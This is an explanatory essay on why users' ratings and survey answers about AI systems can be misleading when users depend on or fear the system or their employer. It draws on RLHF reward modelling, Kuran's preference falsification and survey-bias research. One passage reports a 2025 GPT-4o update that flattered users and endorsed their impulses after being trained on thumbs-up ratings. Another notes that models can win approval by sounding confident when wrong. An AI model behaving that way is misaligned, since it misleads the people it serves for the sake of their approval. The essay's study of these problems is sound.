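# Judging user approval when users depend on or fear an AI system

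## What user approval is used for and what can make it misleading

User approval is any favourable response users give an AI system, such as a thumbs-up, a high star rating, a warm remark in the chat or a good mark in a satisfaction survey. Developers train new models to get more of these responses, and compare models by counting them. Both practices assume that people who say they like a system do like it. This assumption is least reliable when people cannot easily do without the system or worry about who will see their answer.

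For example, a company buys its staff an AI assistant that sends managers reports on how the team uses it. When a prompt in the chat window asks for a rating out of five, an employee who knows about these reports gives the assistant five stars.

The employee is invented, but products much like this are on sale. The AI company Anthropic made in-app surveys and "smart reports" generally available to business customers on 28 October 2026, according to its *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). For each report, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reads a sample of a team's transcripts and sorts the work by type, cost and points of friction. Team leads can run reports on their own groups if the company lets them. The survey card shows the employer's name and a notice that answers go to the employer's administrators. The administrators can download a spreadsheet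 with one row per response. Its columns include the user's email address, according to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, a help page from the feature's trial period.

Anthropic's smart reports hide names unless the employer switches on a setting that lets viewers reveal them, and the software logs each reveal. Anthropic also tells customers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions (*Get started with smart reports*). In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) could not point to a proven case of an employer disciplining someone over the contents of a workplace AI chat. But an employee deciding how many stars to give may know none of this. Heil (2026), who runs workshops on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, writes that attendees keep asking the question in the title of *Can My Boss See This?* Press coverage may not reassure them.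 In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, for example, Wilkins (2026) doubted that the anonymising would prove secure.

### The signals and their two uses

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one bit of information about one answer. A star rating grades an answer or a whole product on a multi-point scale. In a pairwise comparison, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce even graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before training on them (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

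Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, an emoji that users can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. Users gave it to roughly one message in a thousand, often to close a conversation warmly, so it reflects users' mood in a small and particular part of the chatbot's use.

Surveys cover the product as a whole, and their wording can be slanted. The first default question in Anthropic's employer survey is about the most valuable thing the user has done with Claude recently, and how the user could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without Claude. None of the four default questions is about what the user dislikes.

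Other signals come from behaviour. The best known is retention, meaning whether users come back. Han and colleagues also mention whether a user continues the conversation and the tone of the next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes how to train on follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) examines mouse movements and eye tracking. Behaviour looks harder to fake than a rating, since few people would change how they move a mouse to please a manager. But retention can mislead when a company has settled on one assistant, because employees will keep using it whatever they think of it.

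Companies use approval data for evaluation and training. In evaluation, they measure how good a system is to decide, for example, which of two models to release or whether to renew a contract. In training, they change the model so that it produces more of what people rate highly. The employer's survey in the opening case is used only for evaluation, because Anthropic treats the answers as the customer's data. By contrast, Microsoft reviews thumbs-up feedback on its workplace assistant and uses it to improve AI-generated responses, and the employer's administrators can also read what their users submitted. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) also announced a satisfaction rate for the employer's Copilot dashboard, based on the staff's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the past 28 days.

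Employers can also turn off some of these signals. An IT department can disable feedback in Copilot, and Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes how the owner of a business account can do the same for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A workplace may therefore send no complaints because feedback is turned off.

When the same kind of user rating is used both to train a model and to test it, a fault in the ratings can be hard to see. If the ratings favour agreeable answers, a model that has learned to be agreeable will also pass a test based on them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model.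 It then tried the model on a small group of users, with these ratings among the measures, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals. It began to withdraw the update within days.

### How comparisons train a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes its three steps as follows.

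1. People look at a model's outputs and give feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how much people will favour the answer.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher rewards. At this stage the reward model stands in for the people, who could never rate the huge number of answers that training requires.

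The second step needs a rule that links choices to numbers. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

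Training uses the formula to find the rewards that best fit the observed choices. For each pair, the developer's software computes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is close to zero when the reward model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. The software then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty across all comparisons. Single reactions such as hearts provide no pair to compare, so Han and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that an answer would receive such a reaction.

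The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has some underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths, with some random error. This treats choices as reflecting preferences, an assumption economists have questioned for decades. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choosing a thing is not the same as preferring it.

Suppose 100 employees compare two answers about their company's new shift rota. Answer A praises the rota and answer B lists its drawbacks. Privately, 40 employees find A more useful and 60 find B more useful. If everyone chooses honestly, the reward model learns r(A) − r(B) = ln(40/60), or about −0.41, and ranks B first. But suppose 30 of the 60 who prefer B choose A because they expect management to see their choice. A then wins by 70 votes to 30, the learned difference becomes ln(70/30), or about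 +0.85, and the model ranks A first.

Pressure reversed the order of the two rewards because it pushed choices in one direction. If people had only misclicked at random, equally often in both directions and less than half the time, the gap would have narrowed but B would still have the higher reward. Collecting ten thousand more comparisons under the same conditions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

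### Users and annotators

The formula is the same whoever makes the comparisons. Much of the data behind well-known models has come from paid annotators, who compare answers in batches according to written guidelines and usually never rely on the answers they grade. Users, by contrast, send the emails the system drafts, act on its advice and come back to it the next day.

Annotators' ratings can also be distorted. Casper and colleagues note that paying annotators per example rewards cutting corners, and that OpenAI at one stage selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers' judgements. Lambert leaves open whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences given in a workplace carry over to the people who later use the product. These problems concern how carefully annotators work and how well they represent users. An annotator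 who dislikes an answer loses little by marking it down, provided the guidelines allow it.

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users instead of expert annotators, who may not share everyday users' priorities. The argument is good but incomplete, because users may have much more at stake in the system than annotators do, which would give them reasons to answer less candidly.

### Power asymmetry, dependence and exit

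Three features of a user's position matter here. A power asymmetry exists when the system or its operator can help or harm the user far more than the user can help or harm it. The operator may be the company that built the system or, as in the office, the employer that deployed it. A user is dependent if they would lose something important without the system. The loss may be practical, such as the ability to finish work on time, or emotional, such as a nightly conversation. Exit is the user's real ability to stop using the system or switch to another without too much hardship.

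Dependence, power asymmetry and difficulty leaving often occur together, but not always. A freelance programmer may depend heavily on AI coding tools and still be able to switch suppliers in an afternoon. A job applicant interviewed once by an AI system faces a large power asymmetry but has no lasting dependence on the system. The employee who gave the assistant five stars probably faces all three, because the employer controls pay and promotion, the work is now done through the assistant, and giving up the assistant could mean leaving the job.

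Anthropic's default survey comes close to measuring dependence with its last question, which is about what would break or slow down first if the team lost access to Claude tomorrow. A long, anxious answer would show that the team needs the product, but an administrator could easily mistake it for praise.

### Four ways to arrive at five stars

The same rating, from the same desk, could have any of these histories.

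1. It is informed and sincere. The employee has used the assistant for a year, has tried two competitors, checks its work and thinks it excellent.
2. It is falsified. The employee finds the assistant slow and often wrong, but the head of department championed the purchase and the answer may carry the employee's name. Five stars is the safe reply. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification: stating a preference in public that differs from the one held in private, because of perceived pressure.
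3. It is adapted. The employee disliked the assistant at first. Then the company retired the old software, no other way of doing the job remained, and over some months the employee came to like what there was. The liking is real, but it rests on what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that people form in response to limited options.
4. It is mistaken. The employee relies on the assistant's confident summary of a supplier contract. The summary leaves out a penalty clause, and the employee will not learn of the clause until a shipment is late.

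When users falsify their approval out of fear, the remedy is to change who can see their answers. Products already differ in who has that access. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in workspace analytics* describes a dashboard for its workplace surveys, which ask staff about productivity and satisfaction. The dashboard shows administrators combined results but no individual responses. An employee who trusted that arrangement might give an honest two-star rating.

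Privacy would not change the adapted rating, because that employee would give the same five stars even if no one else could see them. A real alternative might change it, such as a month with a different assistant or with the old software. If the rating then falls, the evaluator still has to decide how much the earlier contentment should have counted, which is partly a moral question.

The employee with the contract summary doesn't know about the missing clause. Neither a secret ballot nor a rival product would reveal it, but asking again after the shipment would. Training makes this kind of error worse if nobody corrects it. Casper and colleagues note that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them, and that a model can gain approval by sounding confident when it is wrong.

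The informed employee's approval needs no correction, and correcting it can easily do harm. An evaluator who discounts all praise from people who depend on a system will throw out the opinions of many who know it best.

One person can fit more than one of these descriptions. An employee might fear the manager, have grown used to the assistant and be wrong about the contract. The evaluator then has to deal with the fear first, because someone who is afraid to criticise the assistant will be just as careful when asked whether they would rather have the old software back or whether the contract summary turned out well.

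## Checking whether users have reason to hide disapproval

Even when evaluators can't tell which five-star ratings are sincere, they can find out whether the users who gave them had something to lose by complaining. Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification explains how people in that position decide what to say and why their approval can look stable. Survey researchers have since described four conditions under which people distort their answers, and evaluators can check for those conditions in any AI system.

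### What people weigh before they speak

In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled a society that decides policy by open voting while pressure groups compete for support. He defined a private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot. In the model, people falsify this preference when they have more to gain than to lose by doing so. A policy that few people favour in private can therefore win strong public support.

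In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran described a person choosing what to say as adding up three things:

- the outcome, meaning how far the statement helps to bring about what the person wants
- other people's reactions, such as promotion, friendliness, suspicion or punishment
- the satisfaction of speaking truthfully, or the discomfort of not doing so.

The person then makes whichever statement has the highest total. Suppose an employee is rating the workplace assistant and honestly thinks it deserves two stars. Giving two stars might help get it replaced, though one rating among two thousand is very unlikely to affect the decision, and it might also annoy the head of department. Giving five stars would avoid the annoyance but leave the employee feeling a bit dishonest. If the annoyance matters more to the employee than the dishonesty, they give five stars.

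In a later model of political revolution, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, left the outcome out of the sum, because one person's influence on it is negligible. That leaves

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x).

Here x is the person's private position, on a scale from 0 (keep the government) to 1 (replace it), and y is their public position. R(y) is the value of the reputation that comes with y, and it grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. N(y | x) is the value of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. To keep the model simple, Kuran assumed that everyone publicly backs one side or the other.

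In a hypothetical office, let S be the share of staff who openly criticise the AI assistant. Suppose employees gain reputation equal to the share of colleagues who publicly take the same side, plus up to 0.5 for integrity, with the full 0.5 for a statement that exactly matches their private view. An employee who wants the assistant gone (x = 1) gets 1 − S from praising it and S + 0.5 from criticising it, so this employee criticises it once more than 25% of staff have. A colleague with milder doubts (x = 0.6) does so only once more than 45% have. If management adds a reward of 0.5 for praise, even the first employee criticises it only once more than half have.

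The integrity term matters because without it people's private views would have no effect on what they say. The economist Gordon Tullock had earlier proposed a theory of revolution without such a term, in which people change sides as soon as the other side offers a better reputation. Kuran objected that some supporters of the Shah of Iran stayed loyal at great personal risk, even after he had fallen. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that everyone would rather be honest, but that falsifying is harder on some people than others, and harder in some contexts than others. Giving an insincere star rating probably bothers people less than insincerely denouncing a neighbour. If so, it takes less pressure to distort a rating than a political declaration.

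### Silence, kindness and tactics

Several other kinds of behaviour look like preference falsification but need different treatment. For example, an employee who dislikes the assistant and skips the survey is self-censoring, which means withholding an opinion rather than giving a false one. The missing low score still raises the average rating, so an evaluator needs the response rate as well.

Kuran also distinguished kind lies from hiding one's own preferences under pressure. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient, for example, isn't hiding a wish of their own. Similarly, a user might tell a companion app that its poem was lovely just to be nice, with no pressure from anyone.

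People sometimes vote strategically, choosing a second-best candidate because their favourite can't win, even in a private polling booth where nobody can reward or punish them. An employee who dislikes the assistant might likewise give it five stars because they expect the company to replace it with something worse. Guaranteeing anonymity wouldn't change the rating, since the employee isn't worried about who sees it.

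People who falsify their preferences often also misstate what they know or believe to make the false preference convincing, which is called knowledge falsification. The employee who gives five stars may add in the comment box that the assistant saves two hours a week. Opening a survey with a question about the most valuable thing the assistant has done, as Anthropic's default employer survey does, encourages such a comment. The invented two hours may then be used to justify renewing the contract, and may also mislead colleagues. Kuran argued that when people conceal their objections for long enough, newcomers never hear them and come to support the existing arrangement sincerely. Within a year, a new recruit who has read only praise for the assistant and never used the old software may sincerely support keeping the assistant.

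### How steady approval can collapse

Because people watch one another before speaking, each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak out first. Suppose ten people in a department use the assistant and all ten would rather have the old software back. At each monthly meeting the manager asks for opinions. The ten thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The person with threshold 0 criticises the assistant whatever the others do. Everyone else will criticise it only after seeing at least two critics. They see only one, so they praise it. Later meetings go the same way, and the manager records 90% approval every month.

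Then one of the two people with threshold 2 gets a job offer elsewhere and becomes a little braver, so their threshold falls to 1. At the next meeting they join the lone critic. Two critics are enough for the other person with threshold 2 to speak, three are enough for the person with threshold 3, and so on until all ten have spoken. Stated approval has fallen from 90% to zero, although nobody's opinion of the assistant has changed and the average threshold has only dropped from 4.6 to 4.5.

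A manager who saw only the monthly figures could not have told this department apart from one where nine people were happy. So a long run of high approval is weaker evidence than it looks if people can see each other's answers.

Kuran developed the argument to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone and then seem inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. In his 1991 article *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the same reasoning to eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

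In Kuran's model, public support for a government can collapse when people change their beliefs about each other. A rise in private discontent is not enough by itself. In one of the article's numerical cases, a fifth of the population wants the government gone as strongly as the scale allows, and everybody still supports it in public. In another, public support is also unanimous, but it would collapse completely if people came to think that more than 20% of them backed the opposition. News that many people have been pretending to support the government could be enough to start the collapse. Similarly, a company that published the results of a properly anonymous survey might get very different answers in its next open survey.

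Such collapses are hard to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, discuss a version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model in which groups of 100 people are drawn at random from the same population. Small differences in who is in a group make the cascade stall at very different points, even when the groups' average thresholds are almost identical. Lustick and Miodownik, in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, used computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model explains why political cascades are possible but rare. Most suspiciously high ratings will probably stay high, so an evaluator who suspects hidden disapproval shouldn't expect events to confirm it.

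Complaints that follow a collapse may also be insincere. In the office example above, which uses invented numbers, an employee who mildly likes the assistant (x = 0.4) would start to criticise it once more than 55% of colleagues had done so. When a change of management has made criticising the old system the safe choice, an evaluator should check for false complaints in the same way as for false praise.

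### Four conditions to check

Kuran's theory describes the pressures but gives an evaluator little to tick off. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, are more practical. Sensitivity bias is the error in survey answers that arises because people expect others to judge or punish them for the truth. According to Blair and colleagues, it affects a person's answer if and only if four things are all present, and each can become a question about the users of an AI system:

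1. **Judge.** Does the user have someone in mind when answering? It could be a manager, a company, a spouse reading over their shoulder or the user's own conscience.
2. **Access.** Does the user think that this judge can learn the answer, or make a good guess at it?
3. **Preferred answer.** Does the user think the judge wants one answer more than another?
4. **Cost.** Does the user expect that a different answer would cost them something, or cost someone else something? Embarrassment, money and physical danger all count.

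A "no" to any of the four questions rules out this kind of bias, although the user may still be mistaken or careless. The questions are all about what the user believes, so an employer may have switched off every report and still get guarded answers from staff who don't know that or don't believe it. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a large survey of African countries, differed widely over who they thought had commissioned it. They suggest using surveys and focus groups to find out whom respondents have in mind and what they think those people want. An evaluator of AI systems could do the same with a few dozen users before collecting any ratings.

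It is often easy to make a good guess at how a particular user rated an AI system. If a manager sees that a team of four gave it an average of 4.25 stars, and three members mention that they gave five, the manager knows that the fourth gave two.

Sensitivity bias is broader than preference falsification because it also covers answers people change to avoid costs to others. For example, a user might praise an AI companion's poem to spare its feelings. Kuran would not count this white lie as preference falsification, but the rating is just as inaccurate.

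People do not always misreport their views on sensitive topics. Blair and colleagues used three decades of studies to compare direct questions with an indirect method that hides individual answers. The bias was usually modest, at under ten percentage points. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes, but there was almost no sign of bias in questions about prejudice. Respondents may well find prejudice embarrassing to admit, but a government can do them much more serious harm. This is some reason, when checking an AI system, to look most closely at the harm users expect if they express disapproval.

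### The checklist applied to four systems

The table gives informed guesses at a typical user's answers for four kinds of system. An evaluator would want to confirm these guesses with actual users.

| System | Judge | Access | Preferred answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | The company, or the user's own conscience | The company receives the rating | Praise, presumably | Very little |
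| Companion app with memory | The companion | Yes, if the user answers in the chat | Affection | A colder companion, or a hurt one |
| Employer's mandatory assistant | Managers, administrators, colleagues | Often, and staff may assume it anyway | Usually praise from managers | Standing, promotion, perhaps the job |
| System scoring applicants | The employer or agency, and the system | Applicants can seldom rule it out | Praise and cooperation | The job or the benefit |

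Users of a general chatbot are unlikely to hide disapproval, because most have no reason to think a thumbs-down will hurt them. Two exceptions are worth checking. Anthropic explains that pressing either thumb on Claude.ai shares the full conversation with the company, though anonymously. Someone who has been discussing a divorce may therefore prefer not to press anything, which leads to missing ratings rather than false ones. A user who has followed the chatbot's advice on something important may also not want to admit to themselves that it was bad, and more privacy would not help with that.

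Companion apps are an unusual case because the system being evaluated also receives the feedback. A user who complains in the chat may expect the companion to remember it. If the user believes the companion would turn cold or feel hurt, that belief can affect the rating whether or not it is true. The same user may write a frank review in an app store, where the companion will not see it. A large gap between reviews and praise in the chat would suggest that users may be hiding disapproval, though people who write reviews may also differ from those who keep using the app.

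An employer's assistant can meet all four conditions, as in the earlier survey whose spreadsheet lists each user's email address. But staff may have more than one judge in mind. Colleagues who fear that the assistant will replace them may think badly of anyone who praises it. Blair and colleagues note that different judges can prefer different answers, in which case the biases act in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that fear always inflates ratings.

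Applicants have the most to lose by criticizing a system and usually know the least about who reads their feedback. If a recruitment site asked them to rate their AI interview before announcing who got the job, hardly anyone would want to give it one star. Once the decision is final, a job applicant has less to lose. But a person who must renew a benefits claim every year is never quite in that position, because the agency that asks for feedback today will decide on the claim again next year.

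### How people behave when an AI assesses them

Good evidence shows that people adjust what they say for an AI with power over them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) reported 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They expected people to present themselves as more analytical when an AI was judging them, because people would believe that AI values analytical thinking over intuition.

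In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both standardised effects, calculated by dividing the difference between the averages by the spread of the answers, were about 0.44. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In a sample of 1,166 people representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the effect was 0.30.

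Another experiment came closer to showing how far people had moved from an unpressured answer. Among its 1,138 participants, those who described themselves with no mention of assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. When participants came back at least four days later and met the other kind of assessor, their descriptions changed accordingly. In the researchers' hypothetical example of an employer who accepts only people scoring above 6, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

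These participants had nothing real at stake. To add a real stake, Goergen and colleagues offered 1,789 people a chance to join an exclusive research pool and asked them to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. People who believed an algorithm would judge their ranking placed the analytical attributes higher, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.11). A field test on the freelancing platform Upwork, with 278 applications for an event-planning job, showed an effect in the same direction, but the researchers could not randomly assign applicants to the two versions of the advert.

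Participants' beliefs about the judge seem to drive the effect. Participants who were asked to consider why their assumptions about the algorithm might be wrong described themselves much as they would have to a human assessor. Telling people that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A recruitment firm gave 1,421 real applicants a game-based test without telling them who or what was assessing them. Those who suspected more algorithmic involvement reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

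These studies are strong evidence that people guess what an AI judge will rate highly and supply it, even with little information. They are only indirect evidence about user approval, because participants described themselves and Goergen and colleagues did not ask them to rate the AI. The studies therefore cannot show how many applicants would praise a system they disliked. A simple extension would be to ask applicants to rate the interview, half of them before the decision and half after it, and to tell some of each group that the assessor will see their answer.

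### Signs of dependence in conversations

An evaluator who can't interview users may still find signs in their conversations that they have a lot to lose. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and measured four circumstances that could make such distortion more likely. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on each scale as none, mild, moderate or severe.

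The frequencies below come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's summary of their work. Some are approximate readings from a chart.

| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or divine figure | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
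| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or imminent danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 80,000 conversations a day involving severe attachment. Even at the moderate level of reliance, users have difficulty functioning without the AI and become distressed when it is unavailable. Some in the more serious group worried about message limits or about losing a conversation. Someone in that state might well hesitate to criticise a system if they thought criticism could get it taken away.

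Some of the scales bear more directly on false approval than others. Attachment can make users care about the AI's opinion and give them something to lose by disapproving, since they may put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests. Authority projection suggests that the user cares what the AI thinks of them. Reliance makes losing access worse for the user. Vulnerability is less specific. Sharma and colleagues intend that scale to flag people who are easier to influence, and a recently bereaved user may have no reason to hide an opinion of the chatbot.

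More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still often confuse "none" with "mild" or "moderate" with "severe". The authority scale also flagged conversations in which the user made the AI call them "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Other flagged cases were role-play or servile phrases left in computer code. These cases may partly explain why severe authority projection appears more common than moderate.

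The study also counted conversations rather than people and looked at each conversation separately. One heavy user could account for dozens of the severe cases, while someone who depends on the system but never mentions it would not be counted. The data came from consumer accounts, with technical work screened out, so the reliance scale would miss an office worker who now relies on an assistant for their whole job. To detect that kind of practical dependence, an evaluator would do better to ask what happened during the last outage or how long it would take to switch.

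Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so other companies can run the same check on their own transcripts. But users who learn that someone is searching their conversations for signs of dependence may also worry about how that person will judge them. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that shows researchers only summaries of groups of conversations, which reduces this problem if users know about the tool and believe the description of it.

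### Whether anyone fears a chatbot

For ordinary ratings of a general assistant, checking whether users have reason to hide disapproval is probably more effort than the problem warrants. Few people are afraid of a chatbot, and most users of a general assistant have nothing to lose by pressing thumbs-down. An evaluator who treated their praise as coerced would be mistaken.

Users can have a reason to hide what they think of a chatbot even if they don't fear the chatbot itself. The employee giving five stars fears the head of department, and the benefit claimant fears the agency. Kuran's citizens worried in much the same way about what officials and neighbours would do with the opinions they expressed. An evaluator who asks users whether they are afraid of the AI will therefore miss most of the people with something to fear. It would be better to ask users who they think will see their answer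 and what that person could do with it.

Need or attachment can also give users a reason to hide disapproval without any fear of punishment, as with the companion user who doesn't want to cause hurt. There is less evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues found signs of strong dependence, and users in their study rated potentially harmful conversations above average at the time, but those users may have sincerely liked the conversations. Dependence alone doesn't stop people from complaining. Commuters with only one railway line often complain about it, because they don't expect the company to cancel their train in response. Dependent users have a reason to hide disapproval only if they think they could lose something by complaining, such as access, warmth or a good relationship with whoever controls the system.

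### One user alone with one system

Kuran's theory fits workplaces better than private chats with an AI. In his model, the pressure to hide disapproval comes from other people and grows with their number, and apparent support collapses suddenly because each critic makes it easier for the next to speak. A person alone with a companion app can't see any other critics. A million users could all hide the same complaint from their companions without prompting each other to speak, unless they met somewhere such as a user forum. The warning about sudden collapse therefore applies mainly to teams, public reviews and online communities.

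The outcome also matters here, although Kuran could safely leave it out for a citizen among millions. A user who tells a chatbot that its answer is useless will usually get another answer within seconds. This gives users a reason to be honest that Kuran's citizens lacked, and a good reason to expect franker criticism during a task than in a survey. An employee might tell the assistant that its summary is rubbish, then give it five stars on the employer's form. But if the employer can also read the chats, even the criticism in the chat may be milder than the employee would like.

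People living under a hated government could at least confide in a trusted friend, but some companion users have nobody to confide in. About a quarter of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues graded as showing moderate or severe reliance came from users whose other sources of support had collapsed. If these users talk only to the companion, they may have nobody they would tell that it disappoints them.

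The 1989 model also treats each person's private preference, x, as fixed. Talking to an AI companion every night for a year may change x, and a user who at first only pretended to approve may come to approve sincerely because their preferences have adapted.

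## Asking users in a way that cannot be held against them

Evaluators can decide who asks users for their opinions, who sees the answers and what anyone can do with them, even though they usually can't change what a manager or a company hopes to hear. Experiments with computers, phones and online marketplaces show that these decisions can change the answers people give, though few of the experiments involved modern AI.

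### Who asks the question

People tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks than when someone else does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. In one study, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated the computer's performance on that same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings than the other two groups. A second study, of 30 people using computers that spoke, had the same result.

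To keep the text-based computer from seeming human, the researchers had it call itself "this computer", never "I". But it praised its own teaching, so participants could tell which answer would be polite. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. In the original, the average rating was 5.6 when participants answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on the other one. In the repeat, it was 5.7 on both.

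Heyselaar concludes that people may treat technology socially only while it is new to them. With ten people in each group, the original result could also have been partly luck. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Chatbot users might likewise assume that a feedback form on a separate page is connected to the chatbot.

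We can't learn much from either experiment about a chatbot that says "I" and remembers last week's conversation. A company could find out by asking a random half of its users for a rating inside the chat and the other half on another website.

A computer can also make people franker. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred to or appeased an interviewer more when it was presented as human than when it was presented as a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014) starts from the related idea that people are less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer. But people who readily admit heavy drinking to an AI may still hesitate to tell it that it is bad at its job, so it may be a poor choice for asking users about itself.

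### When the interviewer made the product

In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how people answer when the person asking seems to have a stake in the answer. They interviewed 200 students at an elite science institute and 250 auto-rickshaw drivers, all men in Bangalore. Each man watched a 21-second music video on two identical phones. In most interviews, the interviewer said one phone used her new video player. She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

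Two hundred of the men saw two identical videos. Of these men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so the interviewer's video was about 2.5 times as popular as the other. The ratio ranged from 1.7, when a local woman interviewed students, to 5, when a foreign researcher interviewed drivers through a translator and 35 drivers chose her video while 7 chose the other.

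In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. Each row of the table shows the choices of 50 men.

| Viewers | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
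| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The rise from 4 drivers to 27 is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that a foreign interviewer makes the bias worse is weaker. The gap between the two interviewers was not statistically significant when the videos were identical, and only just significant when one video was worse (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer also came with a translator, so the study can't separate the effect of the researcher's status from the effect of an extra listener.

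Many of the men gave detailed reasons. One student praised a video for its better frame rate and reduced blur, although it was identical to the other video. Dell and colleagues think that many participants sincerely believed what they said. If so, a secret ballot would not have changed their answers. To avoid influencing them, the interviewer would have had to keep quiet about which player was hers.

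An evaluator can add the same check to a survey of AI users by showing them two copies of one answer and labelling one as the work of the company running the survey. Because the copies are identical, any consistent preference comes from the label. That preference could reflect brand loyalty as well as a wish to please, but either way it shows how much the label alone can change a rating.

Dell and colleagues also advise researchers to ask for facts instead of opinions. An employer could ask how many of the assistant's drafts an employee sent unedited last week. Employees can still misreport the number, but the employer can check it against usage records.

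### What online marketplaces learned about retaliation

eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and published each rating as soon as it arrived. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and answer in kind. Suppose a buyer with nine positive ratings complains about a late parcel and gets a negative rating in return. The buyer's record drops from 100% positive to 90%, which may put off other sellers. Many buyers would rather say nothing about the parcel. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, describe how this reciprocity distorts both how much feedback people give and what it contains.

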